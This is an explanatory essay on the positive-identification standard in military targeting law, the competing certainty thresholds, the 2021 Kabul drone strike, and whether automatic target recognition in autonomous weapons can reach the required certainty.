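# Positive identification in military targeting and whether autonomous weapons can meet it

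## What positive identification requires

The orders and doctrine of the United States and its allies require positive identification (PID), which means that a force must be reasonably certain that a person or object is a lawful target before attacking it. In 2003 the command of the US-led ground forces issued all US Army and Marine personnel in Iraq a laminated card with this requirement. The card, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq*, declared enemy military and paramilitary forces hostile and allowed troops to attack them, but only after PID, which it defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who lacked PID had to contact the next higher commander for a decision. The card separately forbade engaging anyone who had surrendered or was out of the battle through sickness or wounds.

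The card was written for a person with a rifle. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. When such a weapon finds its target after launch, the certainty that PID requires must come either from the weapon or from a person beforehand. Whether either is possible depends on what PID requires certainty about.

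### The legal rules behind the standard

The law of armed conflict does not use the term PID. Its main targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the treaty but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

Under the basic rule of distinction, Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects, and both parts must be met in the circumstances at the time. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer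 a definite military advantage. "Use" refers to what the enemy does with an object now, and "purpose" to what the enemy will do with it later. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a school or bridge qualifies only while its location, purpose or use makes it a military objective.

An attacker may target members of armed forces or organised armed groups, but may target civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about which members of armed groups are lawful targets. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, agree with many states that any member is, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes only members with a continuous combat function, so it would count a group's cook as a civilian. Fighters who have surrendered, or who are out of action because of wounds or sickness, are *hors de combat* and no longer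 lawful targets.

Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. How much doubt triggers the presumption is contested, and the United States denies that customary law contains one. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must also take all feasible steps to verify that its targets are military objectives and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking them.

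### From the cockpit to the foot patrol

American forces needed a practical rule that a pilot or a corporal could apply. Marchant (2019), in *Know Your Enemy*, dates the US use of "positive identification" to the late 1980s and cites the military's investigation into the shooting down of an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in July 1988. The standard applied to bombing in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress, quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, a pilot who could not positively identify his target was not allowed to release his weapon. The US military extended the standard to ground combat at the start of operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, as a way to put distinction into practice.

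Against a regular army in open country, a pilot who recognises a tank column usually also knows that he may bomb it. Insurgents wear no uniform, and as Schmitt and Schauss observe, armed groups understand that blending into the population complicates their enemy's targeting, so a soldier on patrol may see a man clearly and still not know whether he may shoot him.

Later definitions were longer. A 2009 instruction of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted by Marchant, ties PID to an object's function and location. It requires reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate target under both the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how troops may use force. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines PID as "a recognition derived from observation and analysis of target characteristics". Its notes add that this recognition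 provides the reasonable certainty that the entity is a valid military objective, and that PID has two components, function and location.

NATO's definition describes an act of perception, in which someone or something looks at characteristics and recognises what they belong to. The note attaches a legal conclusion to that act, as though the conclusion followed from the recognition. It nearly does when the object is a submarine, but it may not follow at all when the object is a building.

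Most of the means on NATO's list are ways of perceiving an object. The first is visual recognition. Electronic support systems intercept an emitter's signals, such as a radar's pulses, and compare them with known types. Non-cooperative target recognition identifies an aircraft from features of its radar return, without needing a reply from the aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a coded challenge that a friendly transponder answers. The list ends with other physics-based techniques and with biometric devices, which can link a face or fingerprint to a named person. Each provides a fact about the object, but classifying the object legally also requires a judgement about what that fact means in the circumstances.

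### Where identification falls in the targeting cycle

How much PID must accomplish depends on what has happened before it. NATO divides deliberate (planned) targeting into six phases. In the first, the commander sets objectives and guidance, choosing among target sets approved by the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body. In the second, staff develop individual targets by locating and describing an entity and working out its function and its significance to the enemy. Intelligence officers check the material for accuracy, and a validation board with a legal adviser decides whether the target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. Targets that pass go onto a joint target list, or onto a restricted list if special conditions apply, while protected entities go onto a no-strike list. In the third phase, analysts match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians.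 In the fourth, the commander approves a prioritised list, which amounts to an order to engage. In the fifth, units plan and fly their missions, and in the sixth, staff assess the results.

Positive identification (PID) comes in the fifth phase, after development, validation and approval. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) describes PID at this point as determining that the person or object about to be struck is the validated target. A lawyer has already reviewed the file, and the aircrew mainly have to match what they see to what is in it.

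Dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the planned cycle, leaves less of this in place. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and Marchant places PID in the "fix" step. A dynamic target may already be on a validated list, but if nobody anticipated it, development and validation have to happen in whatever time remains. In close combat, to which NATO's targeting procedures do not apply, there may be no file. The infantryman with the 2003 card had no board or target list behind him, so his PID had to be a complete legal judgement, whereas PID of a target that has already been validated can be a matching exercise.

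### Type, individuation and status

PID can conflate three questions: what type of thing this is (type), whether it is the target that somebody approved (individuation), and whether the force may lawfully attack it now (status). People outside the military also confuse them. Sari finds at least five senses of "identification" in the debates of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body that discusses autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). These senses range from detection by a sensor, through matching a stored profile and confirming a predetermined target, to classification as a military objective.

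If a tank is correctly recognised just after its crew has surrendered, the type is right, and so is the individuation if the tank is on the approved list. Before the surrender, status would have followed, but the crew are now *hors de combat*, and firing on them would be unlawful. The empty vehicle remains a military objective, which the attacker may destroy once the crew are clear of it. The 2003 card listed surrender separately from PID, so a soldier could have PID and still have to hold fire. The Joint Chiefs' definition can cover surrender within PID, because it requires a target to be legitimate under the law of war. A designer building "PID" into a weapon would therefore get a different specification from each of these American texts, which are six years apart.

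An armed man near an insurgent camp is harder to identify. Schmitt and Schauss ask whether someone seen carrying a weapon and walking towards such a camp belongs to the group or has armed himself against general lawlessness. Suppose he is a farmer guarding his land. A good camera can establish his type, an adult with a rifle. Individuation applies only if he is a named person on a list. The decision therefore depends on his status, and the rifle is weak evidence of that where many civilians own one. Knowing where he came from, whom he meets and what he does next would help more than a sharper image, but it takes time and some knowledge of local life. In the ICRC's view, even proof that he belongs to the group would not be enough without evidence of his role in it. If real doubt remains, he must be considered a civilian under Article 50(1).

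The house that once served as a command post is easy to individuate. Its coordinates match the file, its roof matches the photograph, and a validation board approved this building. But the enemy may have moved out last week. If nobody uses the house for military purposes any longer and nobody is going to, it is an ordinary house again, which Article 52(3) presumes to be civilian. In NATO's terms, the location component of PID is then correct but the function component is out of date. The planned cycle guards against this error only to the extent that its information is current, so the doctrine requires forces to cancel or suspend an engagement if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military.

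The farmer and the house also show why the number of sensors or sources behind an identification can mislead. NATO's list of means is open-ended, joined by "or", and sets no minimum, so on its face a PID can rest on one intelligence source. One source may be enough to establish a target's type but useless for establishing its status. A radar's signal can reveal an air-defence battery, but a telephone's signal places a handset at an address without showing who is holding it or what the building is for. Adding a second source helps only if it bears on the question that is still open. Sari cites reports that Habsora, an Israeli system that proposes targets, cross-references telecommunications, imagery and location data, for example to confirm that a flagged number is at a given address. Such a check strengthens the link between phone and house but doesn't show that the number should have been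 flagged. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that undue reliance on vague or incorrect analysis can give the people who read it misplaced confidence in an identification.

### Combat identification and distinction

Militaries also use the term combat identification, which overlaps with positive identification and is easily confused with it. Combat identification is the process of characterising detected objects, including as friend, enemy or neutral, well enough to decide whether to engage. Its main purpose is often to prevent friendly fire, and it typically relies on identification friend or foe (IFF) systems. A correct reply to an IFF challenge is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since an airliner, a neutral aircraft and a friendly one with a broken transponder will all fail to give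 the military reply.

Combat identification classifies people and objects by allegiance, while the law classifies them by whether they may be attacked, and the two classifications do not always match. An enemy military ambulance is protected, and a civilian family's home may be a military objective if the enemy has set up a headquarters in it. A gunner who mistakenly hits his own side's column has failed at combat identification but has not broken the rule of distinction, which exists to protect civilians. A weapon that never confused friend with foe would therefore solve a serious military problem, but it might still be unable to tell a farmer from an insurgent.

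Positive identification (PID) is related to distinction, the legal rule about whom and what a force may attack, but PID is a state of knowledge that orders require before an attack. A soldier can have PID in good faith and be wrong, or lack it while aiming at an actual enemy fighter. PID also leaves out much of what the law requires. Even when the identification is certain, the attack must still satisfy proportionality, the separate rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

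### A policy, not a legal threshold

Schmitt and Schauss do not think "reasonable certainty" has itself become law, and cite John Merriam's article *Affirmative Target Identification* (2016) in support. They object to the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed level of certainty, while the law requires a judgement that varies with circumstances. Marc Warren, whom Marchant quotes, similarly complained that the term seems to describe a precision that conventional forces cannot routinely attain. Schmitt and Schauss also note that rules of engagement often use PID to impose checks beyond what the law requires, so they do not think the wide use of the term among US-allied forces amounts to state practice establishing a legal threshold.

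The argument rests on how customary law forms, which requires both consistent practice by states and their belief that the law requires that practice. Rules of engagement are poor evidence of that belief because commanders tighten them for other reasons. Marchant cites Afghanistan in 2009, when the commander of the NATO-led force restricted the use of force beyond what the law demanded, partly to relieve political pressure on President Karzai. She nonetheless accepts that if states keep tightening their rules and none denies a legal obligation to do so, the practice could in time point towards a new norm. Israel's report on the 2014 Gaza conflict also used "reasonable certainty" and tied it to the law of armed conflict. But few states have published such standards, and most rules of engagement are secret, so Schmitt and Schauss have the stronger position for now.

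The 2003 card fits their reading. It told a soldier without PID to contact a higher commander "for decision". That commander might have had a drone feed or an informant's report that could identify the target, so the instruction did not permit soldiers to fire without identification. But it left the absence of PID for the chain of command to resolve, whereas no commander can authorise an attack that the principle of distinction forbids. Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law but never looser. A state could therefore rewrite PID for an autonomous weapon, or drop the term from its orders, and its planners would still have a duty to verify targets under Article 57.

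## How much certainty is reasonable certainty

There is no agreed number for the certainty an attack requires. The diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I between 1974 and 1977 never settled how much doubt triggers its presumption of civilian status. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume a person was a civilian until his status was "otherwise established", and a Belgian and British proposal to keep the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose he was about to commit a hostile act. Taken literally, the final wording, "in case of doubt", would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have never fought that way, so they still have to ask how much doubt should rule out an attack.

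### Six standards

Military manuals, a US policy and the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol give six different answers, listed here roughly from strictest to loosest. Sari collects five of them, and Schmitt and Schauss report the sixth, from the 2013 US policy.

| Standard | Where it appears | What it asks of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slight doubt | ICRC Commentary (1987) | Call for more information if even slight doubt remains |
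| Near certainty | US policy (2013) for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields | Be nearly certain of the target, and that the strike will not kill or injure non-combatants |
| Reasonable certainty | French and Spanish manuals | Move from doubt to reasonable certainty before attacking |
| More likely than not | Norwegian manual | Attack only if the target is more likely lawful than not |
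| Substantial doubt | British manual | Treat a person as a civilian if substantial doubt remains after weighing all the information |
| Honest and genuine belief | US Law of War Manual (revised 2023) | Believe in good faith, on more than speculation, that the target is a military objective |

The ICRC's standard requires planners to look again, but it does not specify what they may do if there is nothing more to find. Most lawyers still consider the standard unrealistic. Schmitt and Widmar (2014), whom Sari cites, observe in *On Target* that slight doubt almost always exists in a counterinsurgency, where the enemy hides among civilians. The ICRC itself was more flexible in its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities. Under that guidance, the standard of doubt must reflect the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the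 harm a mistake would do.

Only Norway's standard translates directly into a numerical threshold, more than 50 per cent. Britain's might be stricter or looser. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an armed man is a farmer, he is more likely than not a fighter, yet many people would call that doubt substantial. The British manual adds that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation, so the same level of doubt could rule out an attack in some circumstances but not in others.

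### The US manual after 2023

The American denial that customary law presumes civilian status comes from the 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. Its drafters argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and might encourage defenders to neglect their duty to separate military objectives from civilians. The Pentagon replaced that text in July 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that section 5.4.3.2 now requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

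To overcome the presumption, a commander needs "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. The section sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the military advantage expected. Speculation is not enough, so commanders may not target a man merely because he is of military age. Commanders who meet these conditions and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt".

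Sari was still citing the manual's July 2023 edition in 2026. The rules of engagement are under more pressure than the manual. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* describes a speech to US generals and admirals in which Hegseth attacked "stupid rules of engagement." In US practice, the requirement of reasonable certainty comes from those rules. If a defense secretary removed it, troops would fall back on the manual's standard of honest belief.

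That fallback is vague. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former tactical intelligence officer, argued in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series that the strength of a presumption depends on the proof needed to rebut it. Jurors who know that a defendant is presumed innocent still need to know how strong the evidence of guilt must be. Good faith normally refers to what a commander honestly thinks, whereas reasonableness refers to what the facts would justify. Corn cannot tell from the manual whether a commander breaks the law by sincerely attacking a target that no reasonable commander would have attacked. A military lawyer in the same series found it unthinkable to advise a commander to presume civilian status without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption.

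### A fixed threshold or a sliding one

A fixed threshold would meet both complaints, because instructors could teach it and investigators could apply it after a strike, but it may not suit every situation. A soldier under fire may have seconds to decide, while a drone crew may be able to circle for a day, so a threshold that suits one may be impossible for the other to meet, or far too lax. Sari considers the search for a fixed threshold misconceived, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and on the risk of misidentification. Three proposals address how it should vary.

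Corn's 2012 proposal sets the required certainty in tiers. According to Schmitt and Schauss, he borrowed them from US search-and-seizure law, under which the police need stronger grounds the more they intrude. For enemy soldiers and military equipment, Corn would require only reasonable suspicion, the standard for a brief police stop. An object normally in civilian use, such as the house that once served as a command post, would require probable cause, the standard for an arrest. A civilian suspected of taking a direct part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the information, meaning that the suspicion is more likely than not to be correct. Unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities would require something like clear and convincing proof. Tiers are easier to teach than a continuous scale, but a soldier has to know a target's category before he can look up the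 threshold, and he does not know the category of the armed man near the insurgent camp.

The legal scholar Adil Haque argues that an attacker needs at least a reasonable belief that a person is a lawful target, and sometimes more certainty than that. For the belief to be reasonable, the evidence for it must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming any belief at all. An anonymous tip with nothing to contradict it might meet the first condition but not the second.

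Above the floor, the certainty required depends on what is at stake. Haque describes a soldier who sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier needs the highest of Haque's three levels of certainty before firing. The middle level is enough if they are about to attack a comparable number of soldiers or civilians, and the minimum if they are about to attack substantially more. Haque holds that the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill.

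Schmitt and Schauss think this brings too much moral philosophy into the law. They prefer to balance military necessity against humanitarian considerations case by case, and they write the balance as an inequality. An attack is lawful, so far as confirming the target goes, when:

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The probability of achieving the effect is the product of three factors: the probability that the identification is right, the probability that the strike kills or damages the target, and the degree to which that would bring about the wider effect. Suppose an insurgent commander may be inside a building. Live drone video of him walking in gives a higher probability of correct identification than an informant's report from several days ago. Concrete walls make the strike less likely to kill him. If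 his group can quickly replace him, his death will disrupt its command less. The probability of unintended harm is the probability that the identification is wrong multiplied by the probability that the strike kills or damages whatever it hits.

An attacker may therefore accept more uncertainty about a valuable target than about a minor one. Schmitt and Schauss defend this by analogy with proportionality, where a large military advantage can outweigh considerable civilian harm. One weakness of the analogy is that proportionality concerns harm to bystanders around a lawful target, whereas here the attacker is deciding whether to fire at someone who may himself be a civilian, and no military advantage makes a civilian a lawful target.

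### A worked illustration

Simple arithmetic illustrates how far a sliding threshold can move, though it is not a statement of law, and Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their own formula mechanically. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *H* the harm from a wrongful strike and *M* the harm from missing a lawful target. The expected harm from attacking is (1 − *p*) × *H*, and the expected harm from holding fire is *p* × *M*. Attacking has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *M*). When the target is a person, who is as likely to die in the strike whether he is a fighter or a civilian, the inequality above reduces to the same rule if *M* stands for the value of the effect of his death.

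Suppose the armed man near the camp would be a low-ranking fighter at most, and a wrongful strike (*H* = 9) counts as nine times worse than a missed target (*M* = 1). The threshold for firing is then 0.9. An attacker who is 80 per cent sure faces an expected loss of 1.8 if he fires and 0.8 if he does not, so he should hold fire.

Suppose the man might be about to lead a major assault, so that *H* = 1 and *M* = 3. The threshold falls to 0.25. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 from firing and 0.9 from holding fire, so the calculation supports killing a man who is probably a civilian. Haque's minimum would rule this out, because the evidence does not favour his being a lawful target. Norway's standard would too. On a natural reading, the US manual would also rule it out, since nobody can honestly believe that a man is a fighter while thinking it 70 per cent likely that he isn't.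 Even the loosest standard in the table therefore requires more than a belief that isn't speculative.

Norway's standard also looks less cautious in these terms. A threshold of 0.5 is correct only when *H* equals *M*, meaning that killing a civilian is exactly as bad as letting a fighter go. Anyone who accepts Haque's view of killing and sparing would normally want a higher threshold.

The formula allows only two choices, but the best option is often a third, to keep watching, which Article 57 requires if feasible. It treats a probability of 0.8 the same whether it comes from one informant or a week of surveillance, although the next report could easily overturn an estimate based on one informant. It excludes bystanders because proportionality covers them separately. Someone also has to decide how much military advantage would justify risking a civilian's life, and that person is usually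 on the side that wants to attack. Most importantly, the formula assumes *p* is known, but in practice an attacker has only his own estimate of it.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the US evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and more than 100 Afghan civilians. Multiple intelligence reports focused on the threat of a white Toyota Corolla loaded with explosives (Roll Call, 2021). According to *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* (Mahshie, 2021), a US Central Command strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours three days after the bombing. The cell mistook Zemari Ahmadi, the driver of a white Corolla, for a terrorist operative. US forces fired a Hellfire missile that killed him and nine other civilians. Seven of the ten dead were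 children (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

The Pentagon defended the strike until 17 September, when General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called it a mistake and apologised. According to the Department of Defense's *August 29 Strike in Kabul 'Tragic Mistake'*, he told reporters that the strike cell had reached reasonable certainty, the standard PID requires, and that at the time he had been "confident that the strike had averted an imminent threat".

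Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, published his findings on 3 November. His *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) attributes the decision to strike mainly to how the cell interpreted its intelligence and eight hours of movements by the car and its occupants. The car, its contents and its driver had posed no risk to US forces, and the cell had also misjudged who was in the target area. Said found no violation of the law of war and blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

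Said did not fault the underlying intelligence. According to Janes, he told reporters that the cell had probably failed in connecting it to a particular house and car. The car was the right type, a white Corolla, but many cars fit that description. The cell's belief that it could lawfully attack depended on identifying the particular house and car correctly, and it did not. Eight hours of watching did not correct the error, because confirmation bias leads people to interpret new observations to fit what they already believe, so each hour could make the cell more confident without independently testing its belief.

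McKenzie had said the strike was not rushed. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* contrasts this with Said's conclusion that the compressed timeline hindered the careful analysis that catches such errors. Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during missions, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike.

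Probably none of the six standards would have prevented the strike. The cell had more than speculation, it thought its target more likely lawful than not, and it claimed reasonable certainty. All six standards depend on the attacker recognising his own doubt, so they give little protection when he is confident and wrong. A sliding threshold could make matters worse. After the airport bombing, missing a real car bomb would have been disastrous, so *M* was high and the formula would have allowed a strike at a lower probability. The same fear of another bombing shortened the time for analysis and made the estimate of that probability less reliable.

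People are well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the judgements they make with 90 per cent confidence turn out to be right. One strike cannot show how well calibrated US strike cells are, particularly one scrutinised because it went wrong. It does show that sincere certainty, backed by hours of surveillance and accepted up the chain of command, can be badly mistaken. It also shows how such errors can go unrecorded, since the Pentagon counted the strike as a success for nearly three weeks. Comparing human and machine identification therefore requires a measured human error rate from strikes whose results somebody has checked on the ground, including strikes nobody complained about.

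## Whether automatic target recognition can reach that certainty

Automatic target recognition (ATR) attaches a number to each object it classifies. A designer could make a weapon fire whenever that number exceeds 0.9, the threshold in the earlier example of the low-ranking fighter. Whether this rule would provide the certainty PID requires depends on what the number measures.

### How a recognition system produces a score

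Suppose a drone is using a camera to search for truck-mounted rocket launchers. The software first detects objects by finding patches of the image that differ from their background, such as a warm engine on cold ground. It then extracts features from each patch. In older systems, engineers chose these features by hand, such as an object's length or the position of its hot spots. A neural network instead learns from labelled images which patterns distinguish one class of object from another.

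Next, the software classifies the object by comparing its features with a target profile, the stored set of features that represents a launcher. A profile need not be visual. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) describes anti-radiation missiles that lock onto radio signatures and anti-missile systems that use speed and heading. The comparison produces a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1, and the software flags the object if the score passes a threshold that people have set. A higher threshold gives fewer false flags but misses more launchers.

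A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if the system is well calibrated. Neural networks often give higher scores than their accuracy justifies. Engineers can rescale the scores against labelled test images, but the correction holds only in conditions similar to those in the images. Snow, battle damage or a new viewing angle can make the scores unreliable again.

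Many classifiers also divide a total score of 1 among the classes they know. If those classes are launcher, tank and bus, a crane truck's scores for the three must still add up to 1, and it may score highly as a launcher. An inflatable decoy can score highly too, because the enemy built it to have the features of a real target.

Better calibration cannot fix a profile that measures the wrong thing. A launcher's shape is nearly enough to establish its legal status, but carrying a rifle is only a proxy for being a fighter. Lavender, which the Israeli military uses to propose people as targets, relies on even weaker proxies. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), drawing on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, reports that Lavender combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score. Civilians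 displaced by the fighting also change residence often, so frequent moves are weak evidence that someone is a fighter.

### Why the same system can be right half the time or nine times in ten

Even when testers know a system's error rates, how often its flags are correct depends on the base rate, the share of true targets among all the objects it examines. Suppose the drone examines 1,000 vehicles, finds 95 per cent of the launchers among them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

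| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |

If the required certainty is 0.9, the system meets it among 200 launchers and fails badly among 20, where it does not even reach Norway's "more likely than not". The software is identical in both cases. In general, if *d* is the share of targets it detects, *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags and *b* the base rate, the chance that a flag is right is:

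*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With these error rates, the system reaches 0.9 certainty only when at least 16 per cent of the vehicles are launchers. To reach it with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, engineers would have to cut the false flags from about 20 to two, or 0.2 per cent of the other vehicles.

Confidence scores also depend on the base rate of targets in the data used to calibrate them. If half the vehicles in the test set were launchers, a score of 0.9 means that the vehicle's appearance is nine times as common among launchers as among other vehicles. Where only 2 per cent of vehicles are launchers, a vehicle with the same appearance has a 16 per cent chance of being one. Software can adjust for this if someone supplies the local base rate, but that rate is an intelligence estimate, and the enemy can make it wrong by moving launchers out of the area.

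A second sensor helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 18 of the 19 flagged launchers and on average fewer than one of the 20 other vehicles, so 98 per cent of the vehicles flagged by both sensors would be launchers. But if crane trucks resemble launchers in infrared as well as in daylight, both sensors will flag the same trucks and the second will add almost nothing.

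### What tests and combat have shown

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental targeting program that greatly overestimated its own accuracy. The program had performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) quotes Simpson as saying, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from other angles, so developers increasingly train on artificially generated images.

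Simpson was describing a single experiment from five years ago. Later figures are available for the Pentagon's Maven system, which analyses imagery and other intelligence to propose targets. In 2026 Air Force Times cited Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Maven has changed since then, and a single accuracy rate does not show how many of the errors were false positives. Analysts who are right 84 per cent of the time would also fall short of 0.9 without further evidence.

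The evidence from Ukraine is more recent but less measured. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the same outlet in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His estimate is of missed targets, which are a military loss but don't endanger civilians in the way false flags do. A system that missed half its targets could therefore still satisfy PID if nearly all its flags were right. Matviyuk's company nevertheless has an operator command every strike to protect civilians, as do the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to the outlet. He thinks autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensives against uncamouflaged forces, where the base rate would also be high.

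Some Ukrainian products rely less on automatic recognition. TAF Drones sells a module that, according to the company, keeps a drone on target after jamming cuts its link to the operator. If the operator has already chosen a vehicle and judged its status, the software only has to keep track of that vehicle, which is a problem of individuation.

Recognition errors have killed people even in air defence, which might seem the easiest setting for recognition. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile after its flight path matched the profile of one. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Both were failures of combat identification, and they happened even though hostile missiles are undoubtedly lawful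 targets.

### How far testing can predict failure

Militaries test weapons to find such failures before using them in combat, but the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) doubts that tests can find them all. In its report *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) explains that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, accurate and similar to the data its developers used, and that war makes such data hard to collect. He concludes that these systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

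Holland Michel's earlier UNIDIR report, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), dealt with predictability and understandability, meaning how well people can make sense of what a system does. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises its finding that both depend on the environment and on how well the users understand the system. A good test result therefore applies to a system under particular conditions, and Simpson's program lost its accuracy when the sensor and the angle changed. In 2023, UNIDIR published a primer on synthetic data, one possible remedy.

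Individual failures are "impossible to anticipate", but testers can still estimate how often the software will be fooled. In the launcher example, they would have to show that the system wrongly flags no more than 0.2 per cent of other vehicles. If there were no false flags, about 1,500 independent trials on such vehicles would establish this with 95 per cent confidence. That many trials is feasible on a test range, but the result would apply only where the vehicles, the weather and the enemy's deceptions resemble those on the range.

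Wood accepts that some unpredictability will remain and asks whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. In his view, less predictable systems have fewer permissible uses. This test is sensible, but it relies on the measurements that UNIDIR expects to be least dependable in combat. UNIDIR's position is less absolute than the phrase "known unknowns" suggests. Spazian and colleagues think a weapon that carries out every step of a mission autonomously would probably be infeasible, undesirable or unlawful, but that constrained autonomy in specific tasks and conditions could be lawful.

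### The argument from context

Better measurement would not satisfy critics who object to the kind of task ATR performs. They argue that lawful identification requires judgement of context, which machines lack, so weapons that identify their own targets cannot comply with the principle of distinction. In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, Winter (2020) grants that machines may now observe and recognise better than people do, but finds their judgement so much more limited than people's that using autonomous weapons at that level of technology would be unlawful.

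*Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a CCW meeting of experts, supports the first premise by arguing that soldiers always have to interpret a military rule for the situation in front of them, whereas an algorithm does not apply its rules this way. Hughes (2020) supports the second, arguing that deep learning cannot grasp context and may appear to work as intended when it does not. For example, a network might have learned to recognise the muddy tracks around launchers instead of the launchers themselves, and it would still pass every test in which the launchers had such tracks around them.

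#### When context matters less

Wood disputes the first premise. He argues that in a war between regular armies, distinguishing a tank, a fighter jet or an ammunition depot from a civilian object is mostly a matter of object recognition. He adds that no civilian vessel could reasonably be mistaken for a warship and that an incoming missile can only be hostile. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, similarly names underwater warfare and air defence as settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify.

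This answer works for objects that are military by nature, but recognition can still be wrong. Wood accepts that an anti-tank weapon may strike heavy construction vehicles. His confidence about aircraft is also too broad. It rests on military jets' greater speed and their IFF systems, but a military transport can fly as slowly as an airliner, and IFF can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly.

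People are harder to identify than equipment. Software can recognise a uniform, but the soldier wearing it may be surrendering. Wood cites critical work such as the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), on whether autonomous weapons can recognise surrender. Some critics argue that telling combatants from non-combatants often requires reading intentions. Wood replies that Additional Protocol I protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so a weapon need only recognise the expression, such as raised hands or a white flag. This is a good answer to the claim that a weapon must read intentions, but its reliability in practice would still depend on how often the software missed raised hands through smoke, at night or in the last second of a munition's flight.

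A wounded soldier may be unable to make any gesture. Wood points out that the law protects those who "should be recognized" as out of action, and that whether someone should be recognized depends on the information the attacker has. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming, but the pilot of a jet strafing it cannot. Wood concludes that weak sensors do not by themselves make a weapon unlawful.

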